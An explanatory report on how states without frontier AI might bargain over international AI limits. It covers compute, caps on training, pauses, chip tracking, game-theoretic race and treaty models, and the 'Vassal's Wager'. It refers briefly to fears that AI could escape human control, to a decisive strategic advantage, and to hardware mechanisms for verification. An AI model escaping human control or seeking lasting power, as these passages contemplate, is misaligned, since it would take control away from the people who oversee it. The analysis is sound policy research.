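# AI treaties and the states without frontier AI: bargaining power, the value of compute, and reasons to accept limits

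## Compute, the states that have it, and what a limit on AI would restrict

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Some researchers, governments and company leaders want an international agreement to limit that work because they fear that later models could help people make weapons or could escape human control. Such an agreement would affect every country and might need help from many governments that have no frontier developer. What those governments could ask for in return depends largely on computing power.

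The field calls that power compute. It consists mainly of specialised chips, which sit by the thousand in data centres with their own electricity supply, cooling and networks. Analysts usually measure capacity in H100s, chips that the American firm Nvidia launched in 2022. They measure the size of a single job in arithmetic operations, and most laws and treaty drafts that set a cap use this unit. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in real use, so a thousand of them would take about a month to complete a job of 10^24 operations.

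### Training a model and running it

To train a model, chips process an enormous body of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. The largest known training run as of mid-2026, according to the research group Epoch AI, produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or nearly five months of work for 100,000 H100 chips. Companies also spend heavily on experiments before the final run, which is the smaller part of their research spending on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

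Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run a copy. Serving the public takes more chips because millions of people want answers at the same time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half to run models for around a billion users. That is very roughly one H100 for every thousand users.

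A developer that loses its chips the day after a training run still has the model's weights. For the top open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, these come to about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. But a model needs chips for as long as it runs, and the service stops when they do. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Valtonen, speaking as Finland's foreign minister, said that computing power "cannot be stored like grain", so a country should know who controls its supply and what happens if it loses access. She added that this had nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. Her worry was about running models, and a government in Nairobi or Lima could share it.

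A country can use chips located elsewhere, as when a Kenyan hospital sends its requests to a data centre in Virginia. Users also do not have to own the chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A state can also host a large data centre whose chips belong to a foreign firm and serve foreign customers. A count of the chips inside a country's borders therefore measures only how much compute the country hosts, not how much it uses or owns.

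The distinction between training a model and running it has also become less clear. After training, a model can give better answers if it makes several attempts or reasons for longer before it replies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) offers an illustration, not a measurement, in which a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when it runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 training operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26, but neither attached any duty to running a model. If governments extend limits to running models, the limits will reach many more countries.

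### Four groups of states

States differ in what they would bring to a negotiation. The frontier states, the United States and China, have the developers that a limit would bind, and their governments have direct authority over those companies. A cap on training would do little unless both states accepted it.

Supplier states make something that frontier AI depends on. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are examples, and all three are rich. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron. A stage of the supply chain where one supplier can stop everyone else is called a chokepoint. *How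 to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes from the concentration of suppliers that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory onwards or, in the worst case, halt production altogether.

Some rich states, such as the United Arab Emirates, Finland and the United Kingdom, mainly buy AI or host it. Some of them have sites and spare electricity for data centres. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share capacity with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Specialising and sharing are of little use to a country that has nothing to specialise in or share.

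The last group consists of middle-income states. India and Brazil have large markets, Peru has copper, and Nigeria and Kenya have regional influence and a vote each in the UN General Assembly. Minerals are a less typical source of bargaining power for this group than one might expect, since the largest cobalt producer, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is a low-income country and the largest copper producer, Chile, is a high-income one. The groups overlap in places. Malaysia, for example, is middle-income but has a sizeable chip-packaging industry and a growing number of data centres.

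These assets give a state leverage only if it can use them to change what another state gains or loses by agreeing or refusing. A large market, for example, gives a government little leverage if the seller would hardly miss the sales.

### Middle powers and middle-income states

Much of the writing on this subject concerns "middle powers", which are not the same as middle-income states. "Middle-income" is a statistical category that the World Bank assigns each July, based on gross national income per person in the previous year. For the year to June 2027, Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the lower-middle band as $1,176 to $4,635 and the upper-middle band as $4,636 to $14,375. The top of the middle-income range is about twelve times the bottom, so the label covers countries with very different incomes.

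"Middle power" is a judgement about influence, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. Writers on AI often use it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) widened that usage, because a definition by wealth would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules in its sample. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model where it is made, "but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it purchase" over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. It sets the frontier at 10^26 training operations, a threshold taken from a Californian law. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada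 both train general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below that threshold.

Even on this wider definition, most of the sample is rich. It comprises nineteen countries and territories plus the European Union. *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (ACPE, 2026), a copy of the World Bank's list published by an American accreditor of pharmacy schools, lists thirteen of the nineteen as high-income and six as middle-income (Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa). Smaller studies also mix rich and middle-income states. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that "technological swing states" can act as go-betweens for the United States and China. Its three cases are South Korea and Singapore, which are rich, and India, which is lower-middle-income. A claim about middle powers may rest entirely on what South Korea or the Netherlands can do, so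 each claim needs checking before it is applied to Brazil.

China is a frontier state but, on the World Bank's list, still a middle-income one. Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group*, which reprints text from Our World in Data, put its income per person at $14,230, $145 short of the high-income line. China is not among the six countries that World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists as moving up a group in July 2026. Sun Xuegong, an economist at a Chinese state research academy, said in Zhou and Ouyang's *High-income status seen around corner* (2026) that China would probably cross the line within one to two years. Until then, any average for upper-middle-income countries that includes China will make the group look far better equipped for AI than Brazil or Peru is. Here, "middle-income state" means one without a frontier developer, unless the text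 says otherwise.

### Whose activity each limit restricts

In a treaty, a limit is a binding restriction on building or releasing AI. Proposals differ widely in whom they bind.

A cap on training compute forbids any training run above a set number of operations. Proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27. A cap of 10^27 would be above every known run, while a cap of 10^26 would restrict a handful of companies, none of them in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped. The strictest cap is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Barnett works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. That cap would stop an Indian or Brazilian laboratory from training a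 large national model from scratch, although neither country is near the frontier.

Barnett says a regime of this type would let everyone keep running existing models, since he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. A state that only uses AI would therefore keep what it has and give up the improvements it would otherwise have bought or downloaded later. But if someone trained a dangerous model anyway, Barnett says governments would also have to monitor how people run models, down to small clusters. The burden would then fall on every country that has such clusters.

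The parties would also have to keep lowering the cap, because better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^24 in a little over four years at the lowest rate, or a little over one year at the highest. Each time the parties lowered the cap, the controls would extend to smaller facilities in more countries, and these are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A treaty that initially affects a few companies could eventually require inspectors in many places.

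A pause stops frontier development for a period or until developers meet some condition. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a conditional version in which developers would agree on shared capability limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the idea but objects that voluntary limits reward the companies and countries that ignore them. Such a pause restricts only the developers closest to those limits. A company years behind could carry on until it reached them too, so a pause might narrow the gap for a country trying to catch up. It would also delay better models for that country's ordinary users.

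Mandatory testing applies to developers before they release a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for compulsory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). A state that builds no frontier models gives up little by supporting this limit, because its own companies face no new duty and its users wait only somewhat longer for a release. It can also make testing a condition of selling in its own market, if developers would not want to lose that market.

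Incident reporting rules require developers or users of AI to notify an authority after it has done serious harm, such as causing a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. They do not restrict research. A law can put the duty on the developer or on the organization that uses the model, such as a bank or hospital. If the duty falls on users, it applies to firms in every country that adopts the rule.

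Chip tracking has the widest reach because it applies wherever the chips are. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. A data-centre operator in Johor or São Paulo would have to register its chips and perhaps admit foreign officials, even if it had never trained a model. Under the treaty drafts, the United States and China would accept the same checks at home.

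The version closest to becoming law is one-sided. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate that smugglers may have moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. In response, legislators were negotiating a Chip Security Act in late 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that requires covered chips to carry or come with a security mechanism when they go to, or change hands within, "a foreign country", with no exception in that clause for friendly ones. Foreign buyers would have to accept checks on their hardware in return only for continued permission to buy, whereas under a treaty they could at least ask for something more.

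That leaves two empirical questions. The first is whether a state without frontier AI can change what Washington or Beijing gains from a limit, or whether only Washington and Beijing can put pressure on the other states. The second is which limits each government would accept, and in exchange for what. A government may want models, chips, revenue or safety, and may already expect to get some of them without signing anything.

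## Models of the AI race: why the same chips are worth more to some states than to others

A government that acquires another thousand AI chips can get two kinds of return from them. The chips do useful work, such as reading scans or checking tax returns, and the value of that work is their economic return. They may also make the country more likely to be the first to build some far more powerful AI. If coming first matters, the chips have a strategic return as well:

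value of one more unit of compute = economic return + (change in the chance of winning × stake)

A country's stake in the race is how much better off it would be if it won than if it lost. Peru and the United States might earn the same economic return on a rack of chips, but the rack could noticeably change only the United States' chance of winning. The United States could therefore rationally pay more for the rack, and would lose more if a treaty took it away.

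In most of these models the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The largest stake in the debate is a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes in every sphere of power and keep that position indefinitely. Researchers disagree about whether AI could give any state such an advantage.

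### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose three states hold 70, 15 and 0.5 units of compute, and each state's chance of winning the race is its compute squared, divided by the sum of the three squares. Economists call this type of rule a contest function. The leader's chance is then 95.6 percent, the challenger's 4.4 percent and the third state's 0.005 percent.

One more unit of compute raises the leader's chance of winning by about 0.12 percentage points, the challenger's by 0.57 and the third state's by 0.04. The leader gains little because it was already almost certain to win. The extra unit triples the third state's compute and multiplies its chance by nine, but only from 0.005 percent to about 0.04 percent. If the stake is the same for all three, the challenger should value the unit most.

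The result depends heavily on the exponent, which sets how strongly the contest favours size.

| Exponent | Leader's gain from one more unit | Challenger's gain | Third state's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 points | 0.57 points | 0.04 points |
| 1.5 | 0.17 points | 0.83 points | 0.23 points |
| 1 | 0.21 points | 0.95 points | 1.15 points |

With an exponent of 1, the race is a lottery with one ticket per unit of compute. An extra ticket is worth most to the third state, which holds the fewest, because the leader's new ticket mostly competes with tickets the leader already has. The claim that a small state has no strategic use for compute therefore rests on an assumption about returns to scale, and any exponent chosen for AI is a guess. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its pace at a given level of capability,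 which suggests a low exponent. But it also assumes that better models speed up research, until the same compute yields progress ten times as fast, and this compounding favours whoever is ahead.

The result is more robust if each state instead adds 1 percent to the compute it has, which is closer to how budgets work. With an exponent of 2, the leader and the challenger each gain about 0.08 points and the third state gains 0.0001. With an exponent of 1, they gain about 0.15, 0.14 and 0.006. Whichever exponent is right, a state with very little compute gets very little strategic return from a purchase proportional to what it already has.

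### Racing, and watching others race

Much of this literature builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose model of an AI race does not include treaties. In the model, several teams each have some capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival.

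Every team is tempted to trade some safety for a better score. If no team knows anyone's capability, and capabilities range from 0 to 1, two teams with full enmity settle on a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams on 80 percent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams but leaves 60 percent for five. In this version of the model, a middle-income state that managed to start a serious frontier programme would make the race more dangerous for everyone, itself included. (In a variant where each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can sometimes lower the risk.)

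Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be transformative. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) leaves more for the loser. In its two-country model, the first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other still gets B because the technology spreads. A country can accelerate by neglecting safety, and if either does, both lose an amount c. If only one accelerates, the cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. Accelerating is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When c is greater, mutual caution is also stable, but each country must trust the other to choose it.

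The model can also include a bystander that will never come first. It gets B if both countries are careful and B − c if either accelerates. Unlike the frontier states, which must weigh the prize against the risk, the bystander faces only the risk, so it prefers caution whenever c is positive, however large the prize. This result is slightly too simple because it ignores time. Acceleration might bring B years sooner, which could matter a great deal to a poor country.

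### The treaty game

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model the decision to join and keep an agreement directly. Their report is about fitting AI chips with a secure processor that could prove to outsiders what the chips had computed, or block forbidden jobs. In the game, two major powers have agreed to limits, and each can keep to them or secretly break them. Once one side detects a breach, the agreement ends and an unrestricted race follows. Four quantities decide the outcome:

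- U(C), the value of the agreement to each side, set at 1;
- U(W), the value of winning the race;
- P(doom), the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both;
- P(W | D), the chance that the side which breaks the agreement first goes on to win.

Losing the race and catastrophe both have a value of 0, so the expected value of cheating is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D), where U(W) is the value of winning and P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins if it cheats. The agreement is stable as long as this product is below 1, the value of complying. If P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), the product is below 1 even for a state certain to win, so a state never gains by cheating.

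In their main case, Aarne and Petrie assume that U(W), the value of winning, is at most 1.5 and that P(doom) is at least 10 percent. They reason that a state would put the value of winning between 2 and 10 if it valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 if it mainly wanted to keep its present position. They base the 10 percent on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They adjust that figure upward because respondents were not asked about a world without coordination. With these values, the agreement holds unless one side thinks it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning by cheating. Quick detection keeps that chance closer to 50 percent.

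The threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. With U(W) at 2 and the same risk, it drops to 56 percent, although a P(doom) of one third would bring it back to about 75 percent. With U(W) at 10, it is only 11 percent. Whether a treaty is stable in this game can therefore depend on how much the two governments want beyond security.

The same condition applies to joining an agreement, except that the sides start out unequal. Aarne and Petrie say that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, given plausible values. In their main case, however, that leader would keep racing, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. It would join if it estimated the risk at more than about 17 percent rather than 10, or valued winning at less than about 1.39 rather than 1.5.

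The laggard could also make up the difference. With a 20 percent chance of winning, it expects only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 from the race, against 1 from the agreement. It could offer the leader concessions worth slightly more than 0.08, such as a larger share of the permitted compute, and still do much better than by racing. Concessions in this game go to the state with the best prospects without a treaty, which is nearly the opposite of the usual view that benefits go to the states furthest behind.

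*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a pause can appeal more to the leading state than to its rival. The paper assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for anyone who races and calculates how bad losing control must be, relative to the value of winning, before each side prefers a joint pause. If the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty, its formula gives a threshold of 0.04 for a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning and 3.1 for the laggard. This pause preserves the leader's odds of eventually winning, whereas Aarne and Petrie's agreement gives both sides an equal share. Whether Washington or Beijing has to be persuaded would therefore depend on whether a treaty preserves the leader's advantage or removes it.

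### A state that cannot win

In Aarne and Petrie's condition, a state with no chance of winning gets 0 from refusing and 1 from agreeing, so it should accept any agreement. Roussel and colleagues' model gives the opposite result. As a laggard's chance of winning approaches zero, its threshold rises to about 4.2, meaning it would keep racing unless losing control of AI were 4.2 times as bad as winning is good. But if a state had a 0.1 percent chance and thought losing control as bad as winning is good, racing while the leader paused would gain it only about 0.2 percent of the value of winning. The model leaves out the price of chips, and any realistic price would outweigh that gain.

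Aarne and Petrie's result comes from counting defeat as equal to catastrophe, an assumption they themselves call unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. For Brazil or Kenya it is less realistic still, because they would not be losing a race they had entered. They would be customers of the winner. Let L be the value, to such a state, of a world in which somebody else wins safely. It should then prefer the agreement if

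U(C) > (1 − P(doom)) × L

With P(doom) at 10 percent and L at 0.9, refusing is worth 0.81, so the state agrees. If L rises to 1.2, refusing is worth 1.08 and the state refuses. L could plausibly exceed 1, because a country that expects to buy excellent AI cheaply from a benign winner should expect to be better off than it is today. The decision of a state that cannot win therefore depends almost entirely on how it expects the winner to treat it and how much the later models would be worth to it.

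### Staying in once the limit applies

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement to cap training compute signed by China and the NATO members, few of which are middle-income states. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. Finke also assumes that the signatories believe unrestricted AI would bring a substantial, sustained rise in GDP growth, and that they rate the danger as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s.

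If AI would raise a country's growth rate for years, the cost of limiting it compounds. If unrestricted AI added one percentage point to annual growth, a limit would leave the economy about 1 percent smaller than it could have been after one year and about 5 percent smaller after five. At two points, the shortfall after five years would be about 10 percent. A single payment on signature would look less and less adequate, and a government that was glad to join might want to leave in year four even if it still thought AI was just as dangerous. Benefits that grow over time, or come up for renegotiation, would better match these growing losses.

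In Finke's scenario, little would physically stop a major power from leaving the treaty. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a state's reputation. Reputation matters more if states with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with states that lack it, and Finke calls it uncertain whether they will. The good opinion of non-frontier states would therefore matter here only while the frontier economies still need their trade.

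Finke recommends a five-year term, with an optional two-year extension and a right to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period reflects a worry that a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to train at the cap and start building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. If no outside country could do this, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. A rich state with no frontier developer could thus weaken an agreement by staying outside it and ordering a large number of chips, though most middle-income states could not afford to.

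Gan's model gives a further reason to doubt that a promise of benefits over five years would last. A follower that starts six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress by diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so the time a secret programme would need to reach the frozen frontier shrinks every month. Stopping such a programme takes more and more monitoring, which in Gan's main example costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

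These results come from an illustrative calibration that starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the dates mean little by themselves. But a government offered chips in year four in return for signing today should discount the offer by the chance that the agreement will have collapsed by then.

### When a limit is worth accepting

A non-frontier state's decision can now be written out. Let Y stand for everything the country has and would lose in a catastrophe, M for what later models would add during the term of the limit, and S for what the agreement itself adds in access to AI. Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe without the limit and p1 the risk with it. The country is better off with the limit if

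(1 − p1)(Y + S) > (1 − p0)(Y + M)

or, rearranged,

(p0 − p1)Y + (1 − p1)S > (1 − p0)M

The left side is lower risk plus secured access, and the right side is the value of the later models given up. Each benefit is weighted by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe the same trade-off in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four scenarios. They rate the risk of losing control as low under an international halt and high under light regulation, but they list slow AI benefits as a drawback of the halt and fast economic benefit as an advantage of light regulation.

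In another illustration, Y is 100 and the agreement offers access worth 2. A worried government thinks the limit would cut the risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. It should accept unless the later models would be worth more than 8.8, a ceiling that falls to 6.7 without the access. A sceptical government thinks the limit would cut the risk only from 2 percent to 1 percent, so its ceiling is 3.0 with the access and 1.0 without. Access raises the worried government's ceiling by about a third and triples the sceptical government's, so benefit sharing makes the largest relative difference to governments that doubt the danger.

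S includes only what the country would not have had anyway, so a subscription that its firms can already buy adds nothing. A credible guarantee of continued supply does count, even if it brings no new chips. If present access is worth 5 and the government sees a one in five chance of losing it during the term, the guarantee is worth 1.

A government can use the condition to decide whether it should want the limit to exist, but not whether it should give something up to secure it. If others will adopt the limit regardless, the government gets the lower risk either way. This free-rider problem belongs with the models of bargaining.

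The type of limit also matters. Mandatory testing only delays later models, so M is small and even a sceptic can agree to it. A long pause makes M large. A cap as low as 10^24 operations would also reduce Y, because it would rule out large national models.

### Strategic stakes outside the main race

AI has strategic as well as economic value for states other than the US and China. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, treats AI as an instrument of national power for any country and concludes that those without control over their own AI risk disadvantage and dependence on foreign supply chains. A middle-income state may have a hostile neighbour, and criminals and foreign agencies will attack its banks and ministries whether or not it has entered the AI race.

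The contest function also applies to rivalry between neighbours. Suppose two regional rivals hold 0.5 and 0.4 units, and the exponent is 2. The larger has a 61 percent chance of prevailing, and one more unit raises it to 93 percent. In the global race, the same unit added 0.04 points. The regional stake is smaller than world dominance, but a 32-point better chance at even a modest stake can easily be worth more than a 0.04-point better chance at an enormous one. So middle-income states may well get a large strategic return on compute from regional rivalries.

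This changes the case for a limit less than one might expect, because neither neighbour trains frontier models and a cap on frontier training takes nothing directly from either. They need compute to run models, and the cap leaves both with the models that already exist. It would hurt a state whose rival had better access through a powerful patron, and that state would have good reason to insist on equal access in the treaty. Similarly, a cyber defender needs models about as good as the attacker's, so a limit that holds back both reduces the need for later models, while one that holds back only those who obey it would increase that need. Governments with weak cyber defences should therefore care a good deal about verification, even though they have no frontier training of their own to verify.

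Another objection is that the prize may be smaller than single-winner models imply, since none of them demonstrates their assumption that the winner gains lasting power over the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports several doubts. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat AI-enabled attempts to neutralise nuclear deterrents, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others think espionage would soon erase any lead. New ideas also have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. The paper adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. Belief in the prize can therefore cause much of the damage in a race, whether or not the prize is real.

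If the prize for winning the race is smaller, a chip's strategic return shrinks for every state and its economic return makes up more of its value. The great powers then have less reason to race. Under Roussel and colleagues' formula, losing control of AI must be 1.6 times as bad as winning is good before two evenly matched states each prefer a joint pause. This threshold assumes that the winner takes all, which the formula represents as an advantage of 1. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.8.

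The Council on Foreign Relations article *The AI Balance of Power* describes a related hope among middle powers, including India, Japan and the rich Gulf states, that spreading AI through an economy will matter as much as inventing it. The article treats this as doubtful if advanced models can be used to develop AI. Probably the most important open question in these models is whether AI speeds up AI research enough for a small lead to grow, since the answer affects both the exponent and the stake. Labs already use AI heavily in their research, but a leader's advances can speed up everyone's progress without widening its lead.

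### Progress and the price of access

The most serious objection for a middle-income government is that AI progress itself makes access cheaper. Better methods deliver a given capability with less compute, and each new generation lowers the price of the last. Measured prices have fallen very fast. A treaty that slows progress might prevent price cuts worth more than any benefit it provides, in which case M has been badly underestimated.

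How much of the discount would disappear depends on what the limit forbids. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not stop AI from improving, since data and algorithms would keep getting better. Chips would also improve, and companies would still compete to run existing models cheaply. But each time the parties lowered the cap to keep up with better methods, they would deliberately cancel part of that gain. Cheaper ways to run existing models add little new danger compared with cheaper ways to train stronger ones, so the parties could choose not to limit the former. This would protect most of what users in poorer countries get from progress, although it would also make misuse cheaper.

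A user country would also keep gaining during a pause, because it would still be catching up with capabilities that already existed. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes the gap with the leader at a rate of about 10.6 percent a month. If that rate applied to a country that did no research of its own, which is a generous assumption for most, the country would close about 72 percent of the gap in the first year of a pause and 92 percent by the end of the second. The pause would mainly hurt it later, once it had little left to catch up with. By this reasoning, a user country would lose much less from a short pause than the pause's length suggests, but it would lose a lot if the pause lasted ten years.

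### The Vassal's Wager

All of this assumes that an agreement is on offer. Without one, a middle power that cannot win the race can still ally itself with a superpower and hope that its patron wins and then respects its sovereignty. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a summary of a longer paper about how states would behave without international coordination, calls this the "Vassal's Wager".

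In the worked example, the third state's extra unit of compute raised its own chance of winning by 0.04 points. The same unit would raise the leader's chance by three times as much and the challenger's by about fifteen times as much. A state with a little compute, or a site and electricity for it, has more influence on who wins if it hands them to the leader or the challenger than if it uses them itself, though the winner would then be another state.

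The ally can hope to keep its sovereignty only if its patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and gets there without a war between the great powers. The model predicts such a war if a laggard sees that it is about to lose for good and attacks. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that even in the best case the ally gives up its autonomy completely, because it would have no recourse against anything the patron chose to do.

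Invented numbers illustrate how demanding this is. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 to the ally, a win by a patron who respects it 1.2, any other survivable outcome 0.3, and a catastrophe 0. If the patron has a 70 percent chance of winning and a 60 percent chance of keeping its word, and the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the wager is worth 0.61. If both chances rise to 90 percent, it is worth 0.93, still less than the agreement. Even then, the respectful win would have to be worth more than about 1.3 for the wager to be the better choice. But a state left on its own faces the same risk of catastrophe as the ally, so the wager can be sensible when no treaty is available, even if it would be a poor choice with a treaty on offer.

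The ally is relying on the patron's promise, but nothing obliges the patron to keep it after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States might reassure other governments. Its proposals include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern how models behave, building hardware that blocks certain capabilities, and setting rules on who may use the systems and how. Such measures would raise the 60 percent in the example. They would have to be in place before the patron wins and be hard to undo afterwards, and the ally would need a way to check them.

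An ally could instead bargain for its reward in advance. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers should use their leverage while the United States still needs their help to beat China. The essay is about liberal democracies with influence over AI, such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of them rich. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates, also rich, as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its capital, energy and location to secure access to advanced American models. A middle-income state can try the same, but it has less to offer and might have to trust that more of its reward will come later.

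An ally also has to know what its patron is trying to win. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, finds that neither superpower has settled on what winning would mean, and describes military victory as only one of several competing views. If AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own development, there may be nothing decisive to win. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that even then, middle powers could lose diplomatic influence if companies from the superpowers automate large parts of the middle powers' economies. An ally would have given up its independence for a victory that never came, and its economy would still depend on its patron's models.

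## Models of bargaining: where a state without frontier AI gets its influence

A state that cannot win the AI race can still influence an agreement if another party would lose by not reaching terms with it. The economist Albert Hirschman explained the basic logic in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Two countries that trade both gain, but the one that would lose less if trade stopped can more convincingly threaten to stop it. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2 percent of Germany's imports. Germany could have replaced them fairly easily, while Bulgaria had nowhere else to sell so much.

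A loss matters in bargaining if it remains after both sides have had time to adjust. In *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) call the immediate harm from a disruption "sensitivity" and the lasting harm "vulnerability". A Brazilian call centre that lost its American model might stop work for a week and be running on a Chinese one by the end of the month, so it would be sensitive but not very vulnerable. A country that lost its supply of advanced chips would be vulnerable, because replacing it could take years.

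Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a test of Hirschman's predictions, in which two economists measured how much influence a country could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has more power over its trading partners than one would expect, and the United States has less than the size of its economy suggests. The study covers trade in general, and the United States is much stronger in AI. But governments can link AI to other trade, so Brazil's position on an AI treaty might depend partly on who buys its soybeans.

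### Hubs and chokepoints

Hirschman looked at pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, add that a state can get power from its place in a network. Finance, data and production tend to pass through a few hubs, because firms save money by using the same intermediary as everyone else. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

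To monitor a network hub or exclude others from it, a state needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can compel its operator. In 2019 the United States and its allies met both conditions for the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, so they could monitor it and exclude countries from it. On the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over information but had no institutions for ordering them to cut off another state. AI services seem closer to the banking case, because foreign users send their requests to American companies, and in June 2026 the US government ordered one of those companies to stop serving foreigners.

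Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. This rules out much of what middle-income states sell to the AI industry. Peru's copper matters to data centres, but a buyer can get copper elsewhere. Malaysia has a better claim to leverage, since it has jurisdiction over the data centres on its territory and could disconnect them, but a cloud company can often move the work to another country. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by its result, a bargaining advantage over others in the network. A data centre that its owner can easily replace gives the host very little of that advantage.

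### A bargain over access

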